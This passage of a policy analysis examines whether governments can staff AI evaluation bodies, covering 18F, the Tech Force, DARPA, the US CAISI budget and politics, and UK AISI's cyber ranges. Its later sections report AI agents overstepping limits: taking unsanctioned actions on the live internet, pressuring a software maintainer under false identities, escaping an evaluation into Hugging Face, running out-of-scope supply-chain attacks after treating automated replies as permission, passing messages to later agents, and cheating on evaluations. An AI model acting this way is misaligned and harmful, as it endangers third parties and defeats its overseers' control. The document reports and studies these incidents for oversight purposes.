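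At one o'clock in the morning on Saturday, 1 March 2025, the official in charge emailed 18F's staff to say that GSA was eliminating the team as "non-critical". The team had around 90 employees according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025), or about 85 according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). In ten years it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies. It had helped the tax authority build Direct File, which expanded from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), former staff claim that the official who closed the team had called it "the gold standard" of its field.

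18F also had a poor record with auditors. In 2023, GSA's inspector general found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a shared login for government websites, according to Federal News Network. That would have been a reason to reform the team or replace its managers, but the closure email said instead that the administration was cutting "non-essential consulting". Supporters would say that building software is not non-essential consulting, and the record of projects such as Direct File supports that view.

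### The US Tech Force

Nine months later the same administration began hiring technologists again. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, launched the Tech Force in December 2025, mainly for people early in their careers. By June 2026 nearly 20,000 technology workers had left the federal government under President Trump. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reported that new hires had reduced the net loss to about 16,700.

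OPM finds and assesses the candidates, then puts them on lists that any agency can hire from. The agencies make the offers and pay the salaries. OPM planned to start the first cohort of 1,000 by September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| April | Just over 700 approved candidates on lists sent to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, 10 of whom had started |
| June | About 250 hired, 60 to 100 of whom had started |
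| November | About 500 had started |

The April figure comes from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) and Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026) both put the November figure at about 500. Hiring sped up greatly after June, and OPM still expects to reach its goal, but 500 people replace only about 3 per cent of the net loss.

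Agencies had enough applicants. In June the director of OPM told agency heads that they could choose from 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including students on a cyber security scholarship (Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). Officials said that slow onboarding and rules that give preference to military veterans held up hiring. One of them spent some time on administrative leave for complaining publicly about the veterans' rules.

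The Presidential Management Fellows, an earlier federal scheme with the same division of labour, had similar trouble. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, points out that OPM also chose the finalists for that scheme, and that over ten years half of them on average never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and many candidates probably gave up waiting. The institute suggests that Congress fund the Tech Force directly and that recruits be allowed to start on interim security clearances. An AI institute that has its own budget and does its own hiring avoids the first problem, but it still needs someone else to clear its recruits.

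The Tech Force's listed work includes building applications, improving data and helping agencies use AI, but not evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI thinks adding evaluations would attract better candidates, since few employers outside government can offer the national security part of that work. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tried it.

### How DARPA uses programme managers

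DARPA employs about 100 programme managers, who come from universities, companies, government laboratories and the armed forces and normally stay for three to five years. Each chooses a technical problem and pays other people to solve it, since DARPA has no laboratories.

After joining DARPA from Tufts University, for example, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher proposed a programme on software that hackers cannot break into. New managers have to convince the agency's leaders by answering a standard set of questions that DARPA director George Heilmeier drew up in the 1970s. They must explain what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about their approach, what the programme will cost, and which tests along the way will show whether it is succeeding.

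Once the leaders agree, the manager gets a budget, often tens of millions of dollars, and publishes a call for proposals. Reviewers advise, but the manager has much more freedom to choose than an official at an ordinary science funder, where outside scientists' ratings usually decide. Fisher's programme paid several teams to write software for drones and other vehicles and to prove mathematically that it was free of certain flaws. It paid a separate team to attack the results.

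The manager then visits the teams, checks their progress against the agreed tests, and can move money away from failing work. In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards report that the attackers were given a small drone's source code and six weeks to break into it, but failed. The three authors had managed the programme in succession, so it outlasted two changes of manager. When a programme ends, DARPA hopes that the armed forces or a company will take up the technology.

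Two legal powers make the short terms possible. Since 1998 Congress has let DARPA appoint scientists and engineers without the usual competitive hiring process and pay them above the normal federal scale. A 1970 law lets universities lend their staff to the government. Professors on loan keep their university posts, which removes much of the risk of taking a temporary job, especially for those with tenure. DARPA can reimburse the university for their salaries.

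Britain copied much of this in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, and it began work in January 2023 with £800 million. Its programme directors also serve for a few years and fund outside teams. But ARIA has no military customer, so its directors can choose fields more freely but are less certain that anyone will use the results. The Act exempts ARIA from freedom of information requests and ordinary procurement rules, and prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. ARIA put £59 million into an early programme on mathematical guarantees for the safety of AI systems. Fisher became its chief executive in 2026.

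### Whether these precedents apply to AI testing

Anastasoff and Smith believe the lessons of the digital services are "broadly applicable to all types of government activities" that need technical experts. They ran recruitment at USDS, so they know the subject well but are hardly neutral. Their case is strongest on hiring procedure. Letting specialists choose specialists, approaching people directly and answering them quickly should work for AI researchers too, and AISI already does some of this.

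The comparison with government digital services is weaker on the supply of experts. By 2018 USDS, 18F and a related fellowship had together hired more than 600 people, but they could recruit from an industry in which thousands of companies build websites, a far larger pool than AI institutes have. Anastasoff and Smith suggest that government attracts strong specialists where it is ahead of industry, and give DARPA and NASA as examples. Companies are ahead in frontier AI, so by this reasoning an AI institute's main attraction is the work that only a government can do.

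The larger difference is that the AI safety institutes have to judge a few powerful companies that their staff used to work for and will most likely work for next. Digital services build software for the state, and DARPA pays for research, so neither has to make such judgements.

The older programmes had milder conflicts of interest. USDS recruited from companies including Amazon, and its teams advised agencies to move their systems to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. That was probably good advice, since the old government servers could not cope with millions of users. An agency could also check the advice by comparing prices or asking another supplier. But when a tester reports that an AI model's safeguards are adequate, there may be nobody outside the company with enough access to check.

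The Tech Force accepts closer ties to industry. MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists 37 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that these companies nominate their own employees for temporary government service and help participants find private jobs afterwards. The nominees must take unpaid leave or resign, but the programme expects them to keep their unvested shares. This may be a sensible way to make the job affordable for someone repairing a benefits system, but it would be indefensible for someone testing OpenAI's next model. Ethics officials can review each case, but they need records and cooperation to do so. Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*, reports that in August 2026 the Government Accountability Office could not verify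 that everyone at the Department of Government Efficiency had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest.

DARPA's managers can also favour people they know, and many return to the universities and companies that the agency funds. But a manager and a contractor both want the project to succeed, whereas an evaluator at an AI institute may have to tell a company, a week before a release, that its safeguards do not work. Borrowing staff from universities, as DARPA does, would still suit an AI institute fairly well, unlike secondments from AI developers.

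Knowledge is also harder to keep in AI testing. When an engineer leaves GDS, GOV.UK still runs and a successor can read the code. At DARPA, the outside teams that did the research keep most of what a programme learned after its manager leaves. A 2015 Government Accountability Office review found that DARPA's technologies were more likely to reach users when they belonged to a field of lasting interest to the agency, which suggests that even DARPA needs to keep some knowledge in-house. Tests of frontier models go out of date faster than websites, and code and written guides preserve only part of what their makers learned from failed attempts.

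Amy Gleason, who runs the US DOGE Service, defends its four-year limit on the grounds that people who stay longer lose their private-sector perspective. That may well be true of specialists in elicitation, but the argument is much less convincing for the people who design evaluations and train recruits.

The two precedents also offer different evidence on the innovation claim. The digital services mostly brought in methods that companies already used, such as cloud computing and releasing software in small steps. They did this well, but it is what Hadfield and Clark would expect of a public body at its best. DARPA shows that public employees can start new lines of research, although outside teams make the discoveries. It is a good model for an institute's grants to researchers, but provides little evidence about whether the institute's own staff can invent better tests.

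18F shows most clearly that long-term funding may not protect a team from politics. Its founders paid for it from a large GSA fund because they wanted money that would last from one administration to the next. The fund held $1.29 billion in 2016, but 18F still closed in 2025 because the officials who controlled GSA wanted it gone. DARPA has lasted since 1958, under presidents of both parties, partly because of its results. It also serves the armed forces and pays universities and companies across the country, so many people have a reason to defend it. ARIA is protected by law for ten years, though a future Parliament could repeal that protection. A testing institute has less to offer potential defenders. It spends comparatively little on outside contracts, and the companies that know its work best are the ones it may have to criticise.

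## The American institute: money, leadership and political control

The American institute needs the same kinds of specialist as AISI, but it has had far less money to hire them and far less protection from politicians. Much of its record concerns budgets and dismissals and is little guide to how many experts were willing to join, so it doesn't prove that governments cannot hire AI experts.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

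Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on economic policy, became director of the new US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Two months later the Department of Commerce announced that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, would be head of AI safety and Adam Russell, a former DARPA programme manager, would be chief vision officer. The British were also hiring well-known people at about this time.

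Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That month, news outlets reported a plan to dismiss about 500 NIST employees on probation. Federal recruits usually spend their first year or two on probation, so such a cut would have threatened much of the institute, which was little more than a year old. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff left. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) mentions "significant changes" at the start of Trump's term but gives no number.

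The institute kept testing models after it became CAISI in June 2025, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a narrower task, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. Axios recalls that people expected it to switch from making AI safer to speeding AI up. MacKenzie was closer to the truth in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which described the change as a continuation of the core mission with support from both parties.

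The name change to CAISSI followed the "super intelligence" order of 29 September 2026. The exact day is uncertain, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October. Neither name change needed a vote, because Congress has never written the centre into law. For the same reason, the officials who renamed it could probably merge it with another office or close it.

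### What $10 million a year pays for

CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Fiscal year 2024 ended on 30 September 2024, during Biden's presidency, so the low funding began before Trump returned to office.

The Institute for Progress gives CAISI's budget as $15 million because it also counts a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their technology, lent the centre $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026, or $5 million a year. The loan was mainly for evaluation tools and the safe use of AI by federal agencies, a narrower purpose than CAISI's full mandate. It was due to run out on 30 September 2026, which may be why none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of that month.

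CAISI's headcount is harder to establish than AISI's, but its budget sets a rough limit. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of each person at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10 per cent for other overheads, then 18 per cent of the new total for contractors (10 per cent) and computing (8 per cent). This brings the annual cost per member of staff to about $454,000 ($350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). The last column of the table shows each budget divided by that figure.

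| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding for fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a bill in the House | 44 |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI's full mandate | 185 |
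| $100 million | An amendment to H.R. 9363, since withdrawn | 220 |

These numbers are approximate and include support staff. The centre may have many junior employees who cost less, and it can borrow people whom other agencies pay. By the same method, AISI's £66 million (about $89 million) would support 195 people, and AISI reports about 200. That agreement is partly luck, since British salaries are lower.

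Of 22 staff, perhaps 19 or 20 would be technical, or about three for each of the six teams. A team of three might contain one good cyber specialist, one engineer and one person who can interpret the results, with nobody to take over if one of them left. It would also struggle to test two models at once, which it might have to do because companies do not schedule their releases around testing.

Several politicians have tried to give the centre more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. During that meeting Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported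 the increase.

The committee's $20 million is less than the $27 million the White House had requested for fiscal 2027. The request included $11 million for existing work and $16 million to test frontier models quickly, evaluate Chinese ones and assess progress in the United States and abroad. Officials had written it before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. The bill also came from the science committee, so Congress would presumably need to pass a separate spending law to supply the money. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, so the extra money had apparently not arrived.

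NIST could have raised CAISI's budget from $10 million to $27 million without waiting for Congress. Its account for core laboratory work holds about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of that between projects. The $17 million increase would have taken just over 2 per cent of this flexible money. Other laboratories with their own claims on the money would have lost it, but a government that considered frontier testing urgent could have made that choice.

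The Institute for Progress also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could help NIST, for example by funding fellowships. This support might attract researchers sooner than a federal budget would. But AI developers could be among the donors, which would create the same conflict of interest as taking staff on secondment from them.

### Hiring for tours of duty

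Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that experts in testing and evaluation were especially hard for CAISI to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said this would take more resources.

Kratsios, a senior official in the Trump administration, was accepting part of the recruitment claim. But he was answering a question about money, and he treated recruitment as a problem that money could reduce. He may be too optimistic. A bigger budget would pay for more posts, but it would not raise the pay ceiling unless NIST also used its powers to pay senior scientists above the ordinary federal scale.

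Direct-hire authority already removes some of the other obstacles. In its February 2026 notice for technical staff, NIST told applicants that it would not rank them or apply veterans' preference, one of the rules that delayed the Tech Force. The notice cites a "severe shortage of candidates", but this is one of the standard legal grounds for direct hiring, so it is weak evidence about the number of suitable applicants.

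Other requirements in the notice were typical of federal computing jobs. Applicants had to show experience in information technology that demonstrated, among other things, customer service. A degree could not substitute for that experience, so a doctorate in machine learning was not enough on its own. Recruits also had to accept drug testing. A determined researcher could still qualify with a two-page CV, but one with several other job offers might not bother to apply.

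### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, who had worked at the frontier developer Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the job for four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for the company.

A director with ties to Anthropic would have had a real conflict of interest in judging its models or those of its rivals. The White House could have tried the usual remedies, or checked his background before the appointment. Britain hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and treated their industry experience as a qualification.

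The damage probably went beyond one post. An engineer at Anthropic who read about Burns would have had good reason to doubt that a job at CAISI was secure, and engineers at other companies could wonder whether their employer would fall out of favour next. NIST could not remove that doubt by raising pay.

Chris Fall replaced Burns later in April but resigned in July, and in November the centre still had no permanent director. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs NIST, which has several laboratories and a budget more than a hundred times CAISI's. He can hardly give much time to recruiting evaluators. CAISI may still have research leaders who can attract other specialists, as AISI's did, but it has had little chance to build a stable leadership around them.

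### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The pause was to last while the government carried out a 2 June executive order that directed other agencies to set up a classified process for testing AI models' cyber abilities.

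Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure models.

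Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released its summary on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported order. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. The order most likely covered American companies' models, especially unreleased ones, but not Chinese ones. A report on a model that is already public reveals no company secrets, and it helps the administration show how far China trails the United States. The dates would also fit if officials had relaxed the order after Budd's letter, which praised this kind of work.

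The centre seems to have published no evaluations of named models since July, but it has still issued guidance. In October CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cyber security agency CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which offers ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. In November NIST published draft guidance on human uplift studies. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

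Guidance is no substitute for published evaluations. A company can decide how much guidance to follow, while a published evaluation gives outsiders specific claims to check, including claims about how well the evaluators did their job. If CAISI's best work is secret, the public cannot tell whether its staff are excellent or poor. Secrecy also makes the jobs less attractive, since researchers build their reputations by publishing and AISI lets its staff do so.

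The administration could have had sound reasons for the pause. An exact account of how a model breaks into a network would help criminals, and a classified test loses much of its value once developers can train on it. Those reasons justify withholding methods and some results, but they do not obviously justify withholding a short statement that the centre tested a model and found its safeguards strong or weak.

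### Who the staff answer to

CAISSI is formally part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, but the White House appears to have taken a growing share of the control. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. According to the report, the administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to both men.

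In November the Associated Press reported a milder version from two former officials, who said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, and they differ on whether anyone would change jobs or only gain another boss. Budd's letter gives the general picture some independent support. The Republican senator addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent Lutnick a copy, so in June he already believed that Cairncross and Kratsios could decide what CAISI published.

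If Lutnick did make the invitation, he made it at about the time Burns was removed and Fall took over. That would change how to interpret Kratsios's testimony in July, because he had reportedly been asked to help run the body that he said needed more resources.

Some people think this closeness could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Department of Commerce had shown why CAISI's leaders should be nearer to the decisions. The argument is reasonable, because agencies can ignore a small office inside a standards body, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the export controls for Anthropic's models. AISI has gained from its links to Downing Street and is now part of the Cabinet Office, so its success is little evidence that evaluators should stay away from the head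 of government.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is turning model safety into a matter of national security and secrecy, which would leave less attention for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

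So far the critics have the better evidence. The White House's reported role goes back to about April, but by November the centre had no increase in its allocation and no permanent director. Its public evaluations apparently stopped over the same period. More money could still come in a later budget, and some influence may be invisible from outside, because advice that changes a president's mind is seldom made public. But influence that nobody can observe is a poor reason to give up publication, which outsiders can check.

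An institute can work closely with the White House and still keep some independence. Its director could brief the White House every week and still have a fixed term and a legal right to publish after a security review, but Congress would have to grant both. Without them, an evaluator who finds a fault in a favoured company's model is protected only by the goodwill of the officials who are told about it.

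By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent public tester, and it may also prefer a voluntary one to a regulator that can fine it. If the centre owed its budget to lobbying by the firms it tests, it would have replaced one kind of dependence with dependence on those firms.

### Unable or unwilling

The American record is weaker evidence for the recruitment claim than it first seems. The government did attract people with the right background, including Christiano in 2024 and Burns in 2026, but it then removed Burns for reasons apparently unrelated to his skill. Congress also held the budget at $10 million for three years, enough to pay about 22 people, or about a tenth of AISI's staff. The record therefore doesn't show whether the institute could have recruited 200 people with more money.

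Two administrations, several sessions of Congress and NIST's leaders all bear some responsibility for the centre's small size. NIST's leaders had flexible money that they could have moved to it. The Trump White House did ask for $27 million for the centre, and the administration seems to have wanted a somewhat larger testing body under tighter control.

Supporters of the recruitment claim could still cite Kratsios's testimony and the pay ceiling. Even with $100 million, CAISSI might fill most of its ordinary posts but not those for elicitation. Nobody can rule that out until Congress provides the money. But if the centre stopped hiring in September because it had run out of money, it was short of posts and may have had enough candidates.

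A better argument for doubting public expertise in the United States is that political neglect can cause the shortage of experts that the recruitment claim describes. A researcher choosing between CAISI and METR may not care whether the government is unable or unwilling to protect its experts. If each new president can change the centre's purpose, and officials can remove its director in a week, cautious people will stay away, and after a few years the centre will be short of experts.

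That argument only partly supports regulatory markets. The officials who licensed and audited private regulators would need money from Congress and would answer to the same White House. A president who could stop a testing centre from publishing could also tell a licensing office to be lenient with a regulator whose clients he favoured. Private regulators would have the advantage of being able to keep their engineers through a change of government, but the public office that judged them would be as exposed to political pressure as CAISI is now.

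## What government evaluators have produced

AISI and its American counterpart have published enough test results, software and accounts of their own mistakes for outsiders to judge some of their work. Most of what they have published concerns cyber security. AISI publishes far less about its chemical and biological tests, presumably because the details could help an attacker.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

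AISI first tested models' hacking skills on public capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple, too unlike real networks, and did a poor job of representing the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack across several machines.

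The best known of AISI's cyber tests, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps was sensible because a pass rate would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

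The table also includes results the AI Security Institute published in May and results from Zero Energy, a harder range it announced on 1 December. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
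| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI concluded from the May results that a newer version of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do. The counts for The Last Ones only weakly support this. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in total, the probability of a gap at least this wide would be 0.37 under Fisher's exact test, a standard check on small samples. AISI had better evidence from its second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

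AISI had warned in April that The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. Zero Energy, which was meant to be harder, simulates a company doing sensitive research, with security software on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

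A mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first. The models still had no login details and devised new techniques to get further, so the achievement was real. But the test does not show whether they could have got in from outside, or how accurate AISI's prediction would have been without the error. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

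AISI's hardest range also had no human defenders watching the network, nearly two years after Ghanem named missing defences as a weakness of older tests in February 2025. Both Astra models reached the limit of the test, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

### The July 2026 failure

AISI made its most serious public mistake while comparing an older cyber range with a new one. In ten of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

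Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The runs were not independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A single bad run may therefore have led to others.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

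AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they reached the internet without escaping from their sandbox. It had also switched off the filters that companies use to block cyberattacks. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack but, as OpenAI noted in its own account, did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation live. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

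AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of giving weaker models open internet access and did not reconsider soon enough. Its own work had given it reasons to reconsider. In March it had released a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April, as AISI reported, an agent in one of its own sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it and identified a human operator. Four days before the July activity began, AISI published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The failure was more one of management than of skill, because AISI's researchers understood that agents look for unintended routes but its routine procedures did not yet reflect this.

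The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so it has applied at least some of the changes to its most demanding tests. The error in Zero Energy's settings endangered nobody outside, but it suggests that AISI still needs to check its environments more carefully.

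Companies had similar failures in the same month. OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI confirmed the cause. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations because a misconfiguration left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes both cases. On the day AISI disclosed its incident, a second independent tester reported similar behaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

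AISI's failure is therefore weak evidence that public employees are less competent than private ones. Companies that pay several times as much made mistakes at least as bad, and OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation. AISI also caught its own problem and published a 35-page technical report. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the companies' incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products. AISI doesn't sell products, although it does have an interest in protecting its budget.

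### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI used lessons from earlier incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The test measured how often the model would attack targets outside the scope of its task by corrupting software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. This time the test ran entirely in simulation, and AISI again turned off the company's cyber filters.

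Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets, which makes vague instructions a less likely explanation for the result.

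AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. If Astra noticed signs of a test, it may have behaved better or worse than it would in reality. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI had reached a more reassuring conclusion in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings could be correct, since a model can behave better on ordinary coding and worse on a difficult hacking task. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected AISI's result, in which Astra's rate was more than four times its predecessor's.

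This is some of the best evidence that a public body can add to what companies know, or at least to what they tell the public. But AISI's method is limited because it started from failures that had already happened. The institute says finding new kinds of failure remains urgent and unsolved.

### What the American institute found

CAISI has about a tenth of AISI's staff and has published less, but one of its findings is unusually well documented. In July 2025 OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI's team later found by attacking the released version. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take over the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

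CAISI at first thought the two flaws in OpenAI's agent were harmless because other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. Its staff then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. This took specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, a combination that sceptics doubt a government can assemble. OpenAI says its work with the institutes improved its security. The company gains from being seen to cooperate, but it had little reason to invent two weaknesses in its own product.

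CAISI's work on Chinese models serves a different purpose, which is to tell American officials how capable and how safe foreign systems are. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated just over three weeks after the model's release. CAISI and AISI also tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. (A closed model is one that its developer does not let people download.)

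AISI has tried to measure how many months open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It matched open models with closed models that had scored about the same and counted the time between their release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models that were four to seven months older. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

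CAISI's official tasks include ensuring American dominance of international standards, so a finding that Chinese models lag is convenient for it. Joint work with British evaluators offers some protection against bias. Outsiders can also download open models and repeat the tests, which they can't do with unreleased American models.

CAISI has also studied how models cheat in agent evaluations, which can make them appear more dangerous than they are. Evaluators look for cheating by searching transcripts with automated scanners, many of which are language models. NIST says CAISI contributed practices from this research to a paper by AISI and other evaluators on how to prepare transcripts, design a scanner and check whether it works.

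The checking matters because cheating may be rare. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and a scanner catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. It will flag 67 transcripts, 49 of them wrongly. An institute that reported all 67 as cheating would be giving more than three times the true number.

### Tools and the innovation claim

AISI released Inspect, its testing framework, in 2024. It is the institute's best-known answer to Hadfield and Clark, who doubt that public employees would invent new methods of oversight. Evaluators use it to assemble a test from standard parts: a set of tasks, an agent, the agent's tools and a method of scoring. For the parcel company test described earlier, the tasks would be the forty variants, and the scorer would check whether the agent had reported the right code word. The team could then test another model without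 changing anything else. According to AISI's *Inspect*, the framework now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

AISI has since released tools for other parts of the work:

- Inspect Scout searches transcripts for signs of trouble, such as faulty environments, refusals, or a model that has noticed the test. It also reads records from several commercial systems, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* explains, so a company need not use Inspect to benefit from it.
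- Transect, which came out in October 2026, helps evaluators follow what an agent did over a long run, choose what to investigate, and check their interpretation against the transcript.
- Optstop decides when a test has run often enough. It continues where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable.

A tool like optstop can save evaluators a lot of money. To estimate a success rate with a standard error of five percentage points, an evaluator needs about 100 runs if the true rate is 50 per cent but only 19 if it is 95 per cent. A typical GPT-6 Astra solution of Zero Energy cost $429, so stopping after 19 runs instead of 100 would save almost $35,000.

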